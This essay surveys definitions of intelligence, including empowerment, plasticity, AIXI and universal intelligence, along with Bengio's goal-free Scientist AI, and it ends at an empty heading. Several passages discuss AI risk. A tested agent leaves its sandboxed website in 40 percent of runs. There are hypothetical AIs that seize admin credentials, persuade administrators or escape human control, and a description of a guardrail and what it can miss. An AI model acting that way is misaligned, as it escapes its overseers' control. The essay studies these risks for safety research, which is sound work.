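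A preference ordering also doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best of three outcomes scores 0.58 bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this with utilities, numbers that express the strength of preferences. Like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, utilities have no natural zero or unit, so a sound measure shouldn't change when someone shifts or rescales them.

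One attempt in the review measures utility relative to the worst outcome, then calculates what share of the expected utility under the baseline comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The score depends heavily on what the worst outcome is, even if it never happens. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely and have utilities of 0, 1 and 10. The best supplies 10/11 of the total, so achieving it scores 0.14 bits. If we add an impossible catastrophe with a utility of −1,000, the same achievement scores 1.58 bits. Another version, based on work by John Wentworth, converts utilities into a probability distribution, but multiplying every utility by ten also multiplies the differences in bits by ten. The review doesn't find a satisfactory measure.

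McCane (2026), in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, tries to measure intelligence without any outside goal. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is the reward an agent can expect across all computable environments, with simpler ones counting more, so somebody has to specify the rewards. McCane instead derives a reward from the environment and a chosen resource, such as energy, running time or program length. Intervention complexity is roughly how much of that resource it takes to bring about an outcome. A computer can calculate it fairly quickly if the resource is the number of actions, but no general procedure can calculate it unaided if the resource is program length.

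One must still choose a resource, though that choice is narrower than the choice of reward. McCane's competence score may be more useful in practice because it compares an agent's performance with the best possible, so an agent gets no credit for being in an easy environment. A separate score, learning efficiency, measures how quickly competence improves with experience.

### Empowerment

We can measure how much control is available to an agent without specifying a goal. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) begins with examples of creatures that benefit from having options. In the board game Othello, players do better on average when they have more legal moves. Money gives people more options, as social status does for chimpanzees. But counting actions isn't enough, because a hundred buttons that all do the same thing offer no choice.

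Klyubin and colleagues therefore treat the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a sequence of actions into the channel, and its own sensors receive a reading some steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most mutual information that the actions could share with the later reading:

E = max I(A; S), over all ways of choosing A.

A is the sequence of actions and S is the sensor reading that follows it. The calculation sets the actions independently of everything else, so it measures influence rather than correlation. Empowerment is zero if the agent's actions make no difference to what it senses. If each sequence of actions has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about.

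Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), give the example of an agent on an endless square grid. At each step it can move to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. After one step it can be in any of 5 cells, so its empowerment is log2 5 = 2.32 bits. There are 25 possible sequences of two steps, but many end in the same cell. Going left and then right, for example, returns the agent to where it started. It can therefore reach only 13 cells in two steps, which gives an empowerment of 3.70 bits. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells.

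If the agent is instead in the corner of a walled grid, where moving into a wall leaves it in place, it can reach 3 cells in one step (1.58 bits) and 6 in two (2.58 bits). It has the same body and five actions as before, but fewer of those actions move it to a new cell.

Unreliable motors also lower empowerment. Suppose that, in the open, the agent's chosen action happens 80 percent of the time and each of the other four happens 5 percent of the time. The agent can still end up in any of the 5 cells, but its choice leaves 1.12 bits of uncertainty about which one, so one-step empowerment falls from 2.32 to 1.20 bits. If all five moves are equally likely whatever the agent chooses, empowerment is zero, even though the agent still moves around the grid. When the noise is less even, choosing every action equally often may no longer be best. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes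 a standard algorithm that finds the best mixture by repeatedly shifting probability towards the actions with the most distinctive results.

POWER, the measure in the theorem about optimal policies, also measures how much control is available, although it averages an optimal agent's success over many possible goals.

### Plasticity

Empowerment covers only the influence of an agent's actions on its later observations. Abel and colleagues call the influence of observations on later actions plasticity. It is the most information that a series of observations could carry into an agent's actions, across a chosen set of environments. An agent that follows a fixed script has no plasticity, because nothing it observes changes what it does.

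Plasticity and empowerment mirror each other. If Alice and Bob play poker, each player's actions are what the other observes, so Alice's plasticity is exactly Bob's empowerment. If Bob wins some of her chips, he has more possible bets, which gives him more empowerment and Alice more to respond to.

Abel and colleagues prove that an agent can't maximise both empowerment and plasticity over the same stretch of time, because their sum can't exceed a limit set by the length of the stretch and the number of possible actions and observations. They illustrate this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end of the corridor, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can learn from the light but can't control it. At the other end, the mouse controls the light completely, so it learns nothing from it. In the rooms between, the mouse has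 some control over the light and can learn something from it.

A very powerful system need not be slow to learn, because the trade-off applies only within one stretch of time, and a system can learn first and act later. Plasticity is also different from knowledge. By this definition, every agent in a deterministic environment has zero plasticity, including the agent on the grid with reliable motors, whose position readings follow entirely from its own moves. Plasticity does help distinguish steering from merely having an effect, because a scripted system may change a great deal but can't correct its course when something unexpected happens.

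### Why danger might lie in control

The argument that control is what matters for AI risk starts from the premise that a system harms people by making something happen. If a program can shut down a power grid, hospital patients are in danger whether the program understands electricity or found a working sequence of commands by chance. A perfect forecaster whose forecasts never reach anyone endangers nobody. Defining intelligence as control already takes a system's effects into account, while defining it as prediction requires a further claim about how knowledge leads to harm.

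Control is also useful for forecasting what a system with a known goal, such as Stockfish, will achieve. We can estimate empowerment without knowing the goal. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) argues that tests built around particular tasks can miss an AI pursuing a goal its testers didn't think of. For example, an AI that obtains an administrator's password can do more than it could before, whatever its goal is.

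The drawback of defining intelligence as control is that intelligence becomes nearly the same thing as power, which is the problem Patel ran into. A measure of control can help us judge whether training will produce a powerful AI only if it describes the system itself as well as its position.

### Is empowerment a measure of skill?

Empowerment, as originally defined, is a property of an agent's situation and interface. The agent in the open has 2.32 bits of one-step empowerment whether it walks purposefully or never moves, because the definition uses the best possible way of choosing actions and ignores how the agent actually chooses. A toddler who could reach every control in an airliner's cockpit would have the same empowerment as the pilot. Klyubin and colleagues say that an agent's potential to change the world generally differs from the change it makes.

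Empowerment also depends on the agent's sensors. In another of their examples, the grid contains a box that the agent can push. With five steps, an agent that senses only its own position has 5.93 bits of empowerment everywhere, as if the box didn't exist. An agent that also senses the box's position has up to 7.79 bits when it is close to the box, because it can tell apart more of the results it could already produce. Anyone who reports an AI's empowerment must therefore choose which effects to count, and the effects that the chosen sensors miss could include the ones that hurt people.

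The time horizon matters as much. An agent in the middle of a closed room three cells by three has the same one-step empowerment as an agent in an open field. Over five steps, the agent in the room can reach 9 cells (3.17 bits), while the one in the field can reach 61 (5.93 bits). But a longer horizon isn't always more informative. Salge and colleagues point out that if an agent can get from any square of a 100-square maze to any other within the horizon, its empowerment is log2 100 = 6.64 bits everywhere, so empowerment can't be used to rank the squares. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after beings so powerful that every situation is much the same to them.

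One reply is to accept all this and still use empowerment as an upper limit on what an AI could do. For a given set of sensors and a given horizon, the information shared between the AI's actions and the later sensor reading cannot exceed the channel's capacity, however the AI chooses its actions. The empowerment of an AI's position therefore limits what even a much more skilled successor could do from there, as far as the chosen sensors register it. This limit is useful to know before giving an AI an administrator's account, but it doesn't help compare two AIs that have the same account.

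Another reply is to narrow the set of policies. Abel and colleagues define empowerment relative to a set of agents, and limits on memory or computing can shrink that set. If the agent on the grid has learned only how to stay put or go left, its one-step empowerment is 1 bit, even if a better agent could do more in the same cell. This gives the right answer for the toddler. But it requires us to find out which policies a system is capable of, which is most of what we wanted to learn from the measure.

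Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows about its situation. Suppose someone rewires a lamp every night so that "up" on the switch is equally likely to mean on or off. For a person who doesn't know the wiring, both positions give the lamp an even chance of lighting, so empowerment is zero. Checking the wiring first raises it to 1 bit. Salge and colleagues state that, on average, knowing more about the state of the world never lowers an agent's empowerment and can raise it.

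Chattopadhyay separates skill from situation by defining two quantities. Realised intelligence is the lift a system produces, so an idle system has none, though it may still be intelligent. Intelligence potential is the largest lift that any policy achieves inside the system's own simulation of the world. It depends on how many of the rare, valid outcomes the simulation identifies. If the system has identified a tenth of these outcomes, weighted by probability, and can make each one it has identified at most 1,000 times as likely, the lift is at most 99.9, provided that the outcomes it missed become no more likely. Because potential is measured inside the simulation, a system with a badly mistaken picture of the world could have a high potential and achieve very little.

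Song and colleagues make the most direct attempt to turn empowerment into a measure of skill. Their "effective empowerment" is the mutual information between the next action an agent actually takes and the state of the world at a randomly chosen later time, averaged over the situations the agent gets into. An agent that always does nothing scores zero. They estimated effective empowerment for language models acting as agents in text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi, where they could also calculate the true values. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. When they stopped telling the models to reason before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

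On copies of real websites, effective empowerment rose with task performance in three of the four areas that Song and colleagues tested, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. These figures come from only four models, all now old, and the correlation across all the website results was just 0.39. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, possibly because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. One model had a high empowerment score on a copy of Reddit while failing its tasks, because in 40 percent of its runs it had left the copy for outside websites. That makes the score a poor guide to success at the assigned tasks, but a safety team would want to know that the model had left the test site.

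The results from a simulated retail help desk are harder to defend. All three models succeeded at no more than 7 percent of their tasks, and the smallest had the highest empowerment. The smaller models kept inventing invalid commands, and each one produced a different error message, so their actions had a lot of influence on what happened next, but none of it was useful.

A further problem for AI risk is that effective empowerment is zero whenever the current situation completely determines what the agent will do, because its actions then have no variation for later events to reflect. A system that had a single fixed goal and always chose the best move could therefore score zero while fully achieving its goal. Song and colleagues largely avoided this problem by giving their agents many different goals, which varied the agents' actions. That approach is reasonable for testing general ability,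 but someone monitoring a system with one fixed goal couldn't rely on it.

The same measure did better at picking out important moments. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, managed to log in on 137 of 182 runs. The average empowerment estimate was 0.268 bits for typing valid login details and −0.094 for typing invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative value is an estimation error. The estimate didn't rely on a reward for logging in or a list of suspicious actions. But Song and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment doesn't capture indirect influence on what others believe and decide, so it might miss an AI that persuaded an administrator to log in on its behalf.

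## The case for defining intelligence as both

Log loss doesn't measure the ability to act, and a toddler in a cockpit can have as much empowerment as the pilot. Definitions that combine prediction and control are meant to avoid both problems. The best known, Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, measures both abilities with a single score. Yudkowsky and Soares instead treat prediction and steering as two kinds of work, and argue that making an AI more capable affects them differently.

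### Universal intelligence, term by term

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

An environment μ is a set of rules, possibly involving chance, that determines which observation and reward follow each action. Because it sets the rewards, it includes the agent's goal as well as its surroundings. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so the weight 2^−K(μ) halves with each extra bit of complexity, as in Solomonoff induction.

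Legg and Hutter cap the total reward at 1 to avoid deciding how far ahead an agent should look. The usual alternative is to multiply rewards by a factor such as 0.95 for every round of delay. A reward of 0.7 is then worth 0.42 after ten rounds and about 0.004 after a hundred. An agent with that factor plans only about 20 rounds ahead, and some tasks require planning further ahead. With the cap, each environment determines how its rewards are spread over time.

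The formula has no term for prediction, but an agent must learn what its actions lead to in order to do well in many environments, because it doesn't know at the start which one it is in. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is a single, fairly complex environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of each action's average reward and picks the action with the highest average nine times out of ten.

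The simple program does badly in some easy environments, for different reasons. In one, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous action. The program can't learn to predict this reward because its table doesn't record its previous action. In another, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward. It can also climb for no reward and slide down in the next round, which earns 16 times what resting would have earned in that round. Resting for ever brings a total of 1/16, while climbing at every opportunity brings 1/3. A program that maximises only its next reward doesn't plan ahead, so it will stay at the bottom even if it predicts every reward perfectly.

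Legg and Hutter criticise passive tests like the C-test because they think success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

### AIXI as a predictor joined to a planner

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence. Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, constructs it by putting a version of Solomonoff induction inside a planner. This version forecasts the next observation and reward for each action the agent might take. The agent then chooses

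a₁ = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (r₁ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁ … eₘ given a₁ … aₘ).

Here a₁ is the next action, e₁ is the observation and reward that follow it, r₁ is that reward, and m is the last round that counts. "Argmax" picks the best next action, each "max" picks the best action in a later round, and each Σ sums over the possible responses to the action before it. The predictor is ξ, and everything else in the formula is the planner.

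The planner applies the formula by working backwards from the last round. For every possible history up to that round, it finds the action with the highest expected reward. It uses these results to choose the action in the round before, and so on back to the present. The agent then acts, observes what happens, gives less weight to the programs that predicted something else, and repeats the calculation.

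Suppose a familiar lever gives a reward of 0.6 every time, while an unfamiliar lever gives either 1 every time or nothing every time, with equal probability. With one round left, the familiar lever is better, because the other gives only 0.5 on average. With ten rounds left, pulling the familiar lever every time gives a total of 6. Trying the unfamiliar lever first, and switching back if it gives nothing, gives an average total of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 × 0.6 = 7.7. The predictor supplies the even odds, and the planner uses them to calculate that trying the unfamiliar lever first is better. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Legg and Hutter among its authors, points out that AIXI needs no separate bonus for curiosity and stops exploring once it is sure enough.

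The order of the steps matters. The formula in *Quantum AIXI* (2025) puts the sum over possible environments outside the later choices. Taken literally, it makes the agent plan as if, from the next round on, it will know which environment it is in. Starting with the familiar lever then appears to be worth 0.6 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.8, and starting with the unfamiliar one 0.5 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.7. The agent would choose the familiar lever in every round and never find out what the other one yields.

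If we remove the planner from AIXI, the predictor can still forecast the reward from each lever, but it has no rule for choosing which one to pull. This matters little if the agent's actions don't affect what comes next. Hutter shows that in a guessing game with known probabilities, the best long-term policy is to guess the most likely outcome in each round.

If we instead replace the predictor with the true rules of the environment, only planning remains. Hutter calls this agent AIμ. Given enough computing power, it plays perfect chess against a perfect opponent. AIXI would have to learn the rules first, and Hutter expects it to learn the legal moves sooner than the goal, because an illegal move could lose the game at once. Without either a predictor or the true rules, the planner can't tell a good action from a bad one, whereas a predictor without a planner can still be useful to somebody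 else.

Combining prediction with control also makes learning harder. Suppose one 20-bit code opens a lock. An agent that tries a wrong code learns only that this code is wrong, so it may fail 1,048,575 times. A predictor that guesses the code one bit at a time and sees the correct bit after each guess makes at most 20 mistakes. Hutter uses a similar example to show that an agent's errors can grow exponentially with the complexity of its environment, whereas Solomonoff's predictor has a much lower bound on its errors.

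Some mistakes are also permanent. In another of his examples, the agent's first action leads either to full reward forever or to none, and the agent cannot know which action is the good one. Whichever it chooses, there is an equally simple environment in which that choice leads to no reward.

No computer can run AIXI. Hutter's limited version runs every program up to l bits long for up to t steps, which takes about t × 2^l steps for every action. When l is 100, that is more than 10^30 × t steps. Genewein and colleagues report that the predictor could in principle do most of the computation. For example, *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes a variant called Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future behaviour instead of searching through every sequence of actions.

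Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to reduce log loss on internet text can be seen as a limited approximation of the ideal predictor. Following AIXI's design would then mean adding explicit planning. They leave open how much of that planning the software around today's models provides, and how much the models have learned to do themselves through further training.

### Dependence on the reference machine

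The weights in universal intelligence depend on the choice of reference machine, as Kolmogorov complexity does. Suppose there are only three environments. Environment A rewards correct guesses about a sequence that the agent can't influence, while B and C reward reaching a particular state, such as the exit of a maze. A pure predictor performs perfectly in A and poorly in B and C. A controller guesses moderately well in A and usually reaches the rewarded state in B and C.

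| Environment | Predictor's reward | Controller's reward | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (guessing) | 1 | 0.6 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B (reaching a state) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| C (reaching a state) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

On machine 1, the programs for A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. The predictor scores 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0.2 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.58, and the controller scores 0.64. On machine 2, the programs for B and C are each one bit longer. The predictor now scores 0.54 and the controller 0.47, although neither the agents nor the environments have changed.

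The total also doesn't show where a score came from. An agent that earned 0.5 in A, 0.8 in B and 1 in C would have the same total as the pure predictor on machine 1, but anyone worried about what an AI might do would want to tell them apart.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the choice was limited to simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be drastic if any machine is allowed. Every computable policy, including "do nothing", can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to suit it. An AIXI built for one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another.

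Their proof relies on a threat that the agent never tests. They choose a policy, then a machine that gives a lot of weight to one environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. Suppose it has 100 times the weight of all the others combined. The agent then sees a 99 percent chance that departing would end all future reward. Since total reward is at most 1, departing is worth less than 0.01, and the agent keeps to the policy as long as it expects more than that from following it. Following the policy never produces evidence against the threat, because the agent's observations are equally likely whether or not the threat is real.

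A rigged machine of this kind needs only about seven extra bits to imitate an ordinary one, so using it would add at most about seven bits to a pure forecaster's log loss, however long the sequence. But the same machine can stop AIXI from ever trying anything new. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent in a guessing game that sticks to a policy that is right only a third of the time, when tossing a coin would be right half the time.

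The objection that nobody would choose such a machine is hard to make precise. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. We could require the machine to be simple by the standards of some ordinary machine, but then we would have to choose the ordinary machine. Extra exploration helps more. An agent called BayesExp eventually comes close to the best possible average reward on any machine, but it must first take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. The problem remains in recent versions of the theory. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also warns that AIXI may never learn to act optimally if it starts with badly chosen weights.

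Genewein and colleagues suggest that the practical remedy may be to train an approximate predictor or agent on as much data as possible from interesting sources. This seems sensible, and a published list of test environments would serve the same purpose for measurement. But the score would then depend on the choice of environments, so it would no longer be universal.

### Why better predictions don't correct a goal

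Universal intelligence scores an agent by averaging its performance over a vast number of goals, each supplied by the environment. A high score shows that the agent could pursue many goals well. It doesn't show which goal the agent would pursue if people stopped supplying rewards, which is the question Yudkowsky and Soares concentrate on.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but both turn other forms of energy into motion. Similarly, the supplement counts a system as intelligent if it predicts and steers, whatever its internal design. The stock market does some predicting when it prices shares, and Stockfish does some steering when it wins a chess game.

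Because log loss rewards honest probabilities, training with it pushes different predictors towards the same answers. If several AIs learn to predict the next image from a webcam pointed at the sky, the good ones will all predict a blue, grey or dark sky. More data and computing power may correct a predictor's mistakes even if nobody has noticed them.

Nothing similar pushes capable systems towards the same destination. Two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled and want opposite results. Yudkowsky and Soares call the destination a "free parameter", meaning that skill at steering does not determine it. They accept that some of the skill is the same for everyone, since a driving instructor can teach people without knowing where they will drive. But driving better only makes people more likely to reach the destination they have chosen.

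I would qualify this argument. Good predictors converge on what they actually observe, but they need not agree about actions that nobody takes. An AIXI agent on the rigged machine forecasts its observations as well as an ordinary agent following the same policy would, yet it predicts with near certainty that any other action would be a disaster. Steering depends on predictions about actions not yet taken, so two systems with the same log loss may choose differently even if they have the same goal.

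Better prediction can also improve behaviour when a goal refers to something the system doesn't yet know. An assistant that aims to do what its user wants will get better at it as it learns to predict what they want. But this works only if the assistant already has that aim, because an AI that aims to deceive the user would benefit from the same predictions.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superhuman predictor could avoid steering altogether, because making good predictions takes work. To predict part of the physical world, a system may need to discover the equations that govern it, which may require designing and running experiments. If the apparatus turns out to need stronger magnets, the system has to change its plan. They count even choosing which thoughts to have, and in what order, as steering, because some orders lead to an answer sooner.

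A real system has limited time, so it has to decide what to think about next. AIXI's predictor doesn't plan anything, but it isn't a counterexample, because it can run every program and never has to make that decision. This doesn't mean a real system must also steer anything outside itself. Unlike ordering magnets, choosing which equation to solve first need not change the world.

### Does a theorem separate beliefs from goals?

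Yudkowsky and Soares support their division with a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. In their summary, anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by probabilistic beliefs and a utility function. "Inefficient" means, roughly, that the system gives up something it values and gets nothing in return. We can score the beliefs for accuracy, but the utility function could be almost anything.

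Their example is Aesop's fox, who jumps for some grapes, can't reach them and decides they are probably sour. Suppose a rabbit who can jump higher then offers to fetch the grapes for a tiny fee, and the fox refuses. If he wanted the grapes, he should have paid the fee, and if he didn't want them, he wasted energy jumping. He would do better if his failure to reach the grapes didn't affect his prediction of how they taste.

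The theorem is narrower than this summary. According to *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. One of them, completeness, requires the agent to prefer one of any two gambles or be indifferent between them. The theorem doesn't imply that an agent who violates an axiom will choose options that are worse by its own standards, and the essay adds that none of the other theorems cited for this purpose does either.

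For example, suppose a woman can't rank a concert against a play, but prefers a concert ticket with a free drink to one without. If she trades the concert ticket and drink for a play ticket, then trades that for a concert ticket without a drink, she has lost the drink for nothing. She can prevent this by refusing any option worse than one she has already given up. Her preferences are still incomplete, but nobody can exploit her in this way.

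The theorem also starts from gambles with stated probabilities, so it can't show that an efficient mind must have probabilistic beliefs. The statistician Leonard Savage later derived beliefs and utilities together, but his axioms also include completeness. Even an agent that satisfies every axiom needn't have a recognisable goal. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to histories in which it twitches in exactly that way and 0 to all others.

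Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker claim. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had argued that such theorems don't lead to goal-directed behaviour, but Grace argues that they do reveal a force in that direction. For instance, an AI that keeps paying for swaps that leave it where it began has a reason to change if it cares about what it pays. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that advanced AI need not be coherent or goal-directed, but will probably face some pressure to become more coherent. If it starts out slightly goal-directed, it may also face pressure to become more goal-directed.

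The critics are right that the theorem can't show that every capable mind divides into beliefs and a utility function. But the argument about destinations doesn't depend on such a strong result. In the earlier cancer example, no improvement in the forecast could determine how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to treat a healthy patient. The same is true for any system that uses forecasts to make choices, even if some of its preferences are incomplete.

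### Reporting the two abilities separately

If prediction and control can improve at different rates, we lose information by adding them together. Takahashi and Hayashi measure learned structure and empowerment separately, each in bits per joule. At room temperature, physics limits the figure for learned structure to about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule for a system that reuses its memory, far more than current hardware achieves. They don't claim the figures are universal, and they compare systems only when the task, time horizon and method of counting energy are the same.

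Dividing by energy is useful for engineering but less useful for assessing danger. An AI that used the entire output of a power station to gain great influence could score poorly per joule. The totals matter more in that case, and the same measurements would provide them.

*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) argues that intelligence requires both prediction and control. A system that perfectly tracks irrelevant fluctuations is not intelligent, and neither is one that has a huge effect on the world but destroys itself. Djordjevic therefore counts only information that helps a system predict or control what matters for its survival or goals, and separately measures how often the system succeeds across a range of environments.

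In a small example, agents see two bits, only one of which determines the right action. An agent that learns the rule and an agent that memorises all four cases both act perfectly in training, and each has one bit of useful information. When the number of irrelevant bits varies, the rule learner's success score is 1.00 and the memoriser's is 0.54. The example is a good argument for testing systems outside their training conditions. But the measure of useful information combines prediction and control, so it wouldn't show which one a system was good at.

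In the example with three environments, reporting scores for guessing and reaching a state separately would give the predictor 1 and 0.2, respectively, and the controller 0.6 and 0.9. These pairs are the same on both reference machines because each agent does equally well in B and C. With more varied tests, somebody would still have to decide how much each test of control should count.

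## The proposal to build predictors that have no goals

Some researchers want to build a system that predicts almost everything well and controls almost nothing, which could be very useful to people who need answers. They believe its understanding could keep growing without making it dangerous, as long as it has few ways to act on the world and no goals. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues compare such a system to the laws of physics in *The Scientist AI*. Gravity pulls an apple down in the same way regardless of who is under the tree, and an accurate simulation of gravity would have no preference about where the apple landed.

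If these researchers are right, better prediction isn't dangerous in itself, and the danger comes from what developers add to it.

### From oracles to the Scientist AI

Earlier proposals mostly limited what a system was allowed to do. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined "oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. In the same year Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI", using Google Maps as his example. The program works out a good route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very advanced AI could consist of many separate services, each with a bounded task, with no single agent in charge.

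Restricting a powerful system's outputs still leaves the problem of how to train it without giving it goals. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that earlier researchers had assumed developers would train an oracle by rewarding it for good predictions, including future ones. Such an oracle could score better by making the world easier to predict. Bengio's own design, the Scientist AI, changes the training method. He founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it.

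Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs all three "pillars of agency" (intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances) to escape human control, so removing any one of them would prevent most such accidents. Their Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but is meant to have no goals, and its only affordance is to report probabilities. They restrict both goal-directedness and affordances in case one restriction fails.

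The proposal defines a goal-directed system as one that prefers some outcomes to others, all else being equal. A program that learns to label photographs by reducing its log loss has no such preference, but it gains one if its developers give one label twice the weight of another. By the same standard, a language model that has learned only to predict text has no goals. It can gain them from further training to please users, or from software that repeatedly has it predict what a person with a certain goal would write next. Pursuing a goal also requires remembering it, so the Scientist AI keeps no memory between queries.

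The claim about the three pillars is more plausible for harm from an AI that turns on its developers than for harm in general, because a system without goals could still explain to a terrorist how to make a weapon.

### Recording claims as claims

People write to persuade, entertain or deceive, so a model that learns to continue their text may also learn to imitate their aims. The Scientist AI's training data therefore label most text as a record that someone made a claim. "The Earth is flat" becomes "this website stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which is true even though the claim is false. The data present only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements as facts.

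Suppose half of a company's new drugs are safe. Its reports call 95 percent of the safe drugs safe, but also 60 percent of the unsafe ones. A model that imitates the reports will write "safe" 77.5 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6). If a model instead treats the reports as evidence, it will assign a drug described as safe a 61 percent chance of being safe (0.475 / 0.775). If an independent laboratory that is right 90 percent of the time then calls the drug unsafe, that chance falls to 15 percent.

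The example supplies the error rates, but a real predictor would have to infer them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, whenever the training data contain "someone claimed x", the predictor must also assign a probability to "x is true" as one possible explanation of the claim. The paper argues that facts will usually become part of the best explanation, because one fact can explain many people's claims in many languages.

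This is plausible for chemistry, where measurements are plentiful. It is less certain for psychology or history, where most of the evidence is what people have said. In those fields, a network might learn to use "x is true" to mean "respected sources say x". The paper explicitly assumes that the network will learn the correct meaning, and suggests testing this with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. It gives requirements for the software that would label the data, but not a finished method.

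### One right answer to every question

The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from combining initial probabilities with all the evidence. As in Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor averages the answers of all the theories, with more weight on those that are shorter and fit the data better. If two equally weighted theories put a new drug's chance of causing liver damage at 40 percent and zero, the average is 20 percent. Ordinary training might instead settle on one of the theories, giving an answer of 40 percent or zero.

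For any consistent question, the posterior gives exactly one answer, so the ideal predictor can't choose an answer based on the effects that answer would have. It can still be wrong if the data are poor. "Honest" here means that the answer depends only on the evidence and the initial probabilities.

Bengio and colleagues add that the preference for short theories makes hidden agendas unlikely. Ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" cut a theory's initial weight by a factor of 1,024. But that penalty is modest, because a theory can cancel it by predicting the full data ten bits better. Their case depends less on the length penalty than on their argument that an agenda would usually make a theory's predictions worse.

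No computer can calculate the posterior exactly, so a neural network has to approximate it. A second component, called the generator or Explainer, proposes hypotheses and lines of reasoning, and the predictor estimates how likely each is to be true. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to checking a proof from an untrusted source. The generator's proposals can be creative or even misleading, as long as the predictor that checks them is neutral.

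### Training that ignores consequences

Consequence-invariant training means that the effects of a model's deployed outputs never influence which model the developers end up with. For example, a hospital choosing between two versions of a program that forecasts admissions may pick the one that better fits last year's records. But it must not try both for a month and keep the one with fewer errors, because a forecast can change whom the hospital admits and so reduce its own errors.

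The rule excludes much of how companies now develop chatbots. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* points out that training a model to please people makes it sensitive to the consequences of its own outputs, and attributes problems such as flattery to this sensitivity. The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, but its training doesn't reward it for causing them.

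*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also gives a mathematical version of the rule. Suppose a future lottery draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If we swapped the two colours throughout the description of the future and made the same swap in the predictor, the training process should treat the altered predictor exactly as it treated the original. A process that favoured predictors for making red more likely would fail this test. The test covers only outcomes that are equally likely under the initial probabilities, and it is hard to apply to a finished system from outside. The paper leaves to future work exactly how the mathematical version relates to the informal rule.

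### The guardrail

Before the system releases an answer, separate software uses the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm would be if the answer were released and if it were withheld. If the difference is too large, the system gives no answer. The same check can cover actions that another AI proposes. Bengio and colleagues also want the check to consider every plausible reading of a safety rule and reject an action that would probably break the rule under any one of them.

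The check measures differences in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. Going from a risk of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 adds about 0.69. Even if the limit for each answer is 0.1, 100 answers whose effects add together could raise the log-odds by almost 10, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 22,000. The safety argument therefore includes a second limit for everything the system releases over its whole deployment.

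Predicting harm well enough to serve as a guardrail requires a great deal of knowledge about control. The guardrail has to model how somebody could use an answer and what an untrusted AI might be planning. Bengio and colleagues accept that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks.

### The 2026 bound

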